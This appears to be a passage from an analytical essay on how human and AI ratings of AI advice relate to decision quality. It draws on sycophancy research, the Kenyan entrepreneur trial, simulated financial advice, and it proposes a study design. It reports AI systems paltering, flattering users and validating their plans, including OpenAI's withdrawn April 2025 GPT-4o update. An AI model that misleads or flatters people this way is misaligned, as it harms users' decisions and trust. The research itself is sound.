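Some of the most harmful statements were examples of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering lowered the true usefulness of a conversation by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.89 afterwards. An answer to the furniture maker could likewise list several workshops that had prospered after moving upmarket and omit those that had closed. A consultant who knew the trade might notice the omission, but a lay rater who checked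 every workshop on the list would find nothing wrong.

In both papers, a language model supplied the training labels. The results from human shoppers show that the resulting chatbots misled real people, but they don't show that labels from real people would have had as large an effect.

Hindsight is also easier to simulate in a shop than in strategy. A television either has the feature or does not, while a simulated relaunch would need assumptions about customers, rivals and the economy over two years. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such long, complicated processes. If a language model ran the simulation and overestimated the prospects of premium brands, raters would see too many successful relaunches. A rater who sees a single failed relaunch may also judge a good decision harshly, as people did in Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias. Showing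 the rater the results of a hundred simulated relaunches would reduce that bias but would not correct bad assumptions.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered ChatGPT users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

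The update added a training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard test results looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update despite these concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would allow such concerns to block a release even when the figures looked good.

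The case supports listening to experts when users' ratings are favourable, but the testers were experienced model designers, not specialists in the subjects on which users wanted advice. Their warning was also vague, since they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from one correct warning how reliable their judgment was.

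Crowd ratings from a thumbs-up button also differ from those given by paid strangers, because the users were rating answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias towards agreement in this situation. Independent lay raters might have avoided some of the problem.

### Would experts correct fashionable advice?

Romasanta and colleagues use the term "trendslop" for the models' habit of recommending the same fashionable strategies to almost any company. Besides differentiation, the models favoured using technology to help workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Giving the models more information about the company made little difference.

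The researchers attribute this lean mainly to the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Rogelberg reports that they think models absorb the associations of words, so that "commoditization" seems outdated and "augmentation" seems progressive. *Mean Articulation Machines* also attributes language models' strengths and weaknesses in strategy to their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data. If that is right, ratings did not create the lean, but they could still strengthen or weaken it.

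Experts may strengthen a model's preference for fashionable strategies, because consultants and business school professors write much of the text that made these strategies fashionable and train the next generation of consultants. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a new MBA or junior consultant who repeats what is popular. A panel of consultants and professors would probably rate the fashionable answer highly. In the worked example, they would put a high weight on received opinion, and training would make the model's advice even more uniform. Crowd raters who had never heard of differentiation might put no weight on received opinion, although they could still prefer the premium relaunch because it sounds more exciting.

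Experienced specialists could do better. Someone who has run a low-cost furniture factory knows when competing on price works, and may recognise from the new timber contract that it would work here. A consultant who reads forty answers in a day may also notice that they all recommend moving upmarket. To see which effect is stronger, researchers could give consultants the same business dilemmas and check whether their choices depended more on the company's situation than the models' did.

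Even experts who saw the problem might have little chance to correct it. Suppose a model recommends moving upmarket in 19 answers out of 20. If a developer shows an expert two of its answers at random, both will recommend moving upmarket about 90% of the time. The expert can then choose the better argument for moving upmarket, but can't use the label to say that the firm should compete on price. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, where a reward model can learn whether agreeing with the user or correcting them is better only from comparisons that include one answer of each kind. The developer could avoid this problem by asking the model to make the best case for each strategy and having the experts compare those cases.

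Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. A similar penalty for fashionable advice would be harder to apply. A developer can identify a false belief when the question has a known answer, but fashionable advice, such as a premium relaunch, is right for some firms and wrong for others. Penalizing all such advice would only replace one uniform recommendation with another.

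Disagreement among experts may encourage another bad habit, which is recommending two strategies instead of choosing between them. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes did this, and Romasanta and colleagues warn against hybrid strategies that lack focus. Suppose five consultants are advising the furniture maker, which has fourteen employees and barely enough cash for one strategy. Two want it to move upmarket, two want it to compete on price, and one wants it to do both. The first four all rank doing both second. When doing both is compared with moving upmarket, it wins by three votes to two, because the consultants who favour low prices support it. It beats competing on price by the same margin. Majority labels would therefore teach the model to recommend doing both, even though four of the five experts preferred a single strategy.

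## How can ratings be checked against decision quality?

Developers often test a new source of ratings by checking whether it agrees with experts. If a crowd or a language model ranks business plans much as investors do, it looks like a cheap substitute for them. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, ran this test on two sets of 60 ventures, one invented by AI and the other taken from a competition. Human experts and several language models compared the ventures in pairs and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed.

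Single verdicts from the models were unreliable. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, tested this by presenting pairs of ventures in both orders. The rate at which a model picked the same venture both times ranged from 80.9%, for GPT-4 Turbo on the AI-written pairs, down to 29.9%, for GPT-3.5 on the competition pairs. Random choices would have matched half the time, so GPT-3.5 was often choosing based on position instead of the venture itself. These models are now several generations old.

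Verdicts pooled across many models, prompts and assumed roles, such as founder or investor, were much closer to the experts', with a correlation of about 0.67 in both sets. The top pooled choice matched the experts' favourite venture in five of ten industries in the AI-written set and four of ten in the other. Human non-experts chose the experts' favourite in two of ten industries in the AI-written set, about what random picks would achieve if each industry had six ventures.

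Csaszar and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2024 paper on strategic decision-making. GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a business school's startup competition, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score from the investors who had judged each plan. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.51 between the model and the judges' average, but only 0.25 between individual judges. Averages are steadier than individual scores, so the two ICCs can't show whether the model did better than the judges. Each plan had about four judges, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages of two such panels would have an ICC of about 0.57, so a second human panel would have matched the first about as well as GPT-3.5 did.

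In the same paper, 250 people with investment experience scored applications to a European accelerator. For each of ten applications, they saw either the founder's plan, with its grammar corrected, or one that GPT-3.5 had written from the founder's description of the problem. GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. Csaszar and colleagues cite the investors' preference for founders' plans that the accelerator had accepted as evidence that the scores were informative. But the accelerator's choice was itself a judgment about the applications, so the preference shows only that the investors and the accelerator agreed.

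Ketkar, one of the paper's authors, says in McCombs School of Business' *Need a Business Plan?* that the AI was also better at predicting which plan would succeed. Supporting that claim would require data on how the ventures performed, because a correlation with judges' scores doesn't show whether the AI predicted success.

### How much does agreement prove?

Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of a with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of b with decision quality. The model's own correlation with decision quality must then lie between these limits:

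a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

The table uses the 0.67 from the venture comparisons for a.

| Experts' correlation with quality (b) | Lowest possible for the model | Highest possible for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

If the experts are only slightly better than chance, a model that agrees with them this closely could be excellent or worse than chance. These extremes are unlikely, but agreement alone doesn't rule them out. Agreement this close guarantees that the model does better than chance only if b is above 0.74. For a single expert whose scores have an ICC of 0.20, b can't exceed 0.45.

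Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret. In the Kickstarter tournament, grading models against the experts' rankings would have penalized the model that best predicted the funds raised wherever it disagreed with those rankings.

### Advice to 640 businesses in Kenya

A field trial avoids this problem by giving people the advice and recording what happens to them. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food joints. They randomly chose 322 to receive a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received a business guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing later changes.

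Over the next two months, the researchers asked all the owners about their revenue and profits and combined the answers into one measure of performance. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect (an increase of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). In a planned comparison of businesses that had performed above or below the median before the trial, performance fell by 0.09 standard deviations among the weaker businesses (−0.15 to −0.03) and rose by 0.19 among the stronger ones (−0.02 to 0.38).

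The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and the gain at over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran, which gives a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

Strong and weak performers sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the assistant's answers, and it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But the groups reported different changes to their businesses. Among weak performers, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Strong performers used more unusual words, which suggests more specific changes. *How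 AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

Otis and colleagues conclude that strong performers were better at choosing and using the advice. This part of their analysis was exploratory, and in an earlier draft they gave a different explanation, that weak performers had asked for help with harder tasks. Differences in the businesses could also matter, since two owners could follow the same suggestion equally well and only one would lose money. The furniture maker would have to sell 50% more to make up for a 10% price cut, but a firm with twice its margin would have to sell only 20% more.

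The quality of advice depends on who receives it. Suppose an assistant can offer a business owner one of two lists, each with four suggestions, and the owner will act on one suggestion. The percentages are invented changes in profit.

| Owner | Varied list: +12%, +4%, −2%, −10% | Cautious list: +3%, +3%, +2%, +2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best suggestion | +12% | +3% |
| Chooses at random | +1% on average | +2.5% on average |
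| Chooses the worst suggestion | −10% | +2% |

A consultant who can immediately spot the suggestion worth 12% may prefer the varied list, but that preference would be the wrong label for an owner who is drawn to the price cut. An expert panel could therefore favour advice that works best for people with the panel's judgment. A developer could reduce this problem by describing the owner to the raters and asking what that owner would probably do with the answer.

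The Kenyan trial tested advice but not raters, because nobody scored the suggestions. A trial could test raters by giving some firms an assistant trained on expert labels and others an assistant trained on crowd labels, but it would need many more firms. The Kenyan trial, with 640 owners, had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the two assistants would take about 6,300 owners, assuming the same precision per firm. Two months is also too short to judge much strategic advice. A premium relaunch usually costs money at first, so even a good one would look bad in the early figures.

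### Financial advice over simulated lifetimes

In a simulation, decades pass in minutes and nobody loses real savings. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used one to test GPT-5.2's advice on spending and investing. The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, first had about 1,000 American adults write the requests they would send to a model. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, repeating the same steps for each year of life:

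1. The program picks a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four kinds of investment.
4. The simulated person follows the advice exactly. The program then draws that year's investment returns and changes in pay or employment at random, and the results carry over into the next year.

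The standard for a good decision comes from life-cycle theory, in which people try to get the most out of their spending over a whole lifetime:

value of a lifetime's spending = sum over all years of β^t × u(spending in year t)

Here β is how much next year counts compared with this year, and u is the benefit of spending, which grows more slowly the more a person already spends. Uneven spending is therefore wasteful. If u is −1 divided by spending, a person who spends $60,000 one year and $20,000 the next is no better off than someone who spends $30,000 in both, even though the first person spends $20,000 more in total. The researchers calculated the best choices under this theory and compared them with the model's advice.

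By this standard, the advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. A third of them owned no stocks, whereas over 99% of the simulated people owned some at some point. More than 20% of respondents at every age had less than $10,000 in savings, while nearly all the simulated people had built a substantial reserve by age 30.

The advice was worse at handling change. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model had them cut their spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. Under the theory, they would have drawn on those savings and hardly cut back. The model also seldom told people to rebalance, so a rise in stock prices left them with a larger share of their money in stocks. In retirement, it had them spend too little. According to the paper's text, more than 85% of its recommended withdrawals were no higher than 4% of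 savings, though a chart puts the share at 98%.

Many financial advisers recommend the 4% limit, so a panel of them would probably have approved the withdrawals that the simulation counts as a failure. The simulation includes the risks of losing a job, earning less, getting poor returns and dying early, but not large medical bills, so the advisers might have a point. Replacing raters with a simulation means relying on the economists who designed it, but they have to write down their assumptions, so a critic can change one and run the simulation again.

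Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated which preferences would make the advice correct. They got a β of 1.044, which describes someone who cares more about next year's spending than this year's. They suggest that the model may be recommending more saving than people would choose to protect them from saving too little. That could be sensible if people follow only part of the advice, but the simulation can't test this because everyone in it follows the advice fully.

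The requests also affected the results. When the researchers replaced them with a detailed prompt that gave all the person's figures and mentioned life-cycle planning, spending fell less after a job loss and the 4% rule mostly disappeared, but rebalancing did not improve. The simulated people had about 4% less wealth at 60 when the requests came from respondents with low rather than high financial literacy, even though both groups had the same luck with jobs and investments. In Kenya, by contrast, strong and weak performers had asked similar questions.

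Women's requests also led to advice to put a smaller share in stocks than men's requests did. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of this gap to differences in what men and women wrote, and the other third to labelling the same request as coming from a woman instead of a man.

Some of these tests don't need a full simulation. MIT Sloan (2026) lists smoothing spending, spreading risks and rebalancing as simple benchmarks for future tools. A developer could check strategic advice similarly by asking the furniture maker's question twice, once with a year's cash in the bank and once with two weeks'. If the model recommends the same relaunch both times, its advice doesn't account for available cash, which should matter.

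Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested models on a simulation closer to business strategy. They had 34 models play a business-school teaching game in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one over eight rounds. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it because they put too much into the established technology.

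GPT-5 was at or near the top of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes. So a model can be popular with users and still do worse at this game than models they like less. But this result depends on how Allen and McDonald weighted the score. The newer models earned high total profits and would have scored better if growth in the new technology had counted for less.

### Higher ratings, similar donations

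Researchers can also check whether people act differently after advice they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including about 150 advisers.

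People rated the model's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, and they rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing by similar margins. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The margin of error for the difference between the model and human advisers runs from about £8 less with the model to £3 more. A moderate effect is therefore possible, though it would be much smaller than the gap in ratings.

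Maier and colleagues suggest that one reason the model's advice and the human advisers' advice led to much the same donations is that both recommended similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, the average was £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for the humans. People have little reason to act differently on the same recommendation, however much better one adviser explains it. The model wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and it affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. A preference label would have rewarded the model for all of this, despite the similar donations.

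No donation is objectively correct, so the experiment cannot show that the model's high ratings were undeserved. The model may have helped people understand the charity or feel surer of their choice. Ratings of business advice could also fail to match what people do. An owner might give a relaunch plan the highest rating but never carry it out, so the firm's later profits would not show whether the plan was good.

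The experiment also casts doubt on tests that ask a model what it would do. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested much less. A panel that rates a model's answers to standard questions may therefore be judging different advice from what users get.

### A study to compare crowd and panel

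The following design would compare the two groups' ratings of the same strategic advice with what happens later.

1. The researchers recruit small firms that face a decision with results within two years. A language model writes a memo for each firm with a recommendation, the calculations and a stated chance of success.
2. They edit each memo into a confident and a tentative version. Both keep the same recommendation, figures and stated chance, but one says that a premium table "will clearly" appeal to existing customers and the other that it "may well".
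3. Lay raters and consultants score the memos out of ten, with the firm's accounts in front of them. Each rater sees only one version of a memo and equal numbers of confident and tentative ones. The researchers archive the scores before any results come in.
4. The firm's owner receives a neutrally worded memo, so the tone the raters saw cannot affect what the firm does. The researchers record whether the owner followed the recommendation.
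5. After one and two years, the researchers compare the firm's profit with a forecast based on its earlier accounts, and note whether it has survived.

Unlike in hindsight feedback, the consequences are real and the raters never see them.

The study could answer the question about tone within weeks. If raters' scores for the same memo have a standard deviation of 2 points, and eight lay raters score each version, 100 memos would be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.3 points. With three consultants per version instead, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.5 points.

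Comparing the ratings with outcomes takes far more memos. Suppose the panel's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later profits and the crowd's have a correlation of 0.2. To compare two correlations, statisticians first convert each one, r, to a scale on which its margin of error hardly depends on its size:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 0.310 for the panel and 0.203 for the crowd. If each group rates a different set of memos, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires:

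memos per group = 2 × (2.80 / (0.310 − 0.203))² + 3 ≈ 1,400

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If the correlations were 0.30 and 0.25, each group would need about 5,400 memos.

Having both groups rate the same memos reduces the number, because a lucky or unlucky firm then affects both correlations similarly. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the two groups' scores are.

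| Memos rated | Correlation between the crowd's and panel's scores | Memos needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets | Does not apply | About 1,400 for each group |
| Same set | 0.3 | About 1,000 in all |
| Same set | 0.5 | About 720 in all |
| Same set | 0.8 | About 290 in all |

Even 720 memos would be expensive. If three consultants each spend an hour on every memo, the work will take 2,160 hours in total, or 54 forty-hour weeks. The firms should also come from different industries and start at different times, so that one recession doesn't affect them all.

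The number of raters per memo could alone decide the result. Suppose one lay rater's scores correlate at 0.12 with profits, one consultant's correlate at 0.20, and both groups have an ICC of 0.20. Averaging 16 lay raters would double their correlation to 0.24, putting the crowd ahead of a single consultant even though each lay rater is worse. The researchers should report results and costs for several group sizes.

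A more serious problem with comparing scores and profits is that a rater who recognises well-run firms may give their memos high scores, and those firms may then do well whatever the advice. The forecast in step 5 removes only part of this effect. To remove the rest, the researchers could recruit only owners willing to follow either of two memos recommending different courses, then toss a coin to decide which memo each firm follows. Each group of raters would mark the memo it preferred for each firm. If a group's labels reflect decision quality, firms should do better when they are assigned the memo that group preferred.

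The coin toss can show which group judges better only when the crowd and the panel prefer different memos. If following the better memo raises performance by 0.2 standard deviations, about the gain estimated for strong performers in Kenya, the researchers would need results from roughly 790 such firms. If the groups disagree about a third of firms, the researchers would have to collect labels for about 2,400. But they would have to track only the 790, because the labels come before the coin toss.
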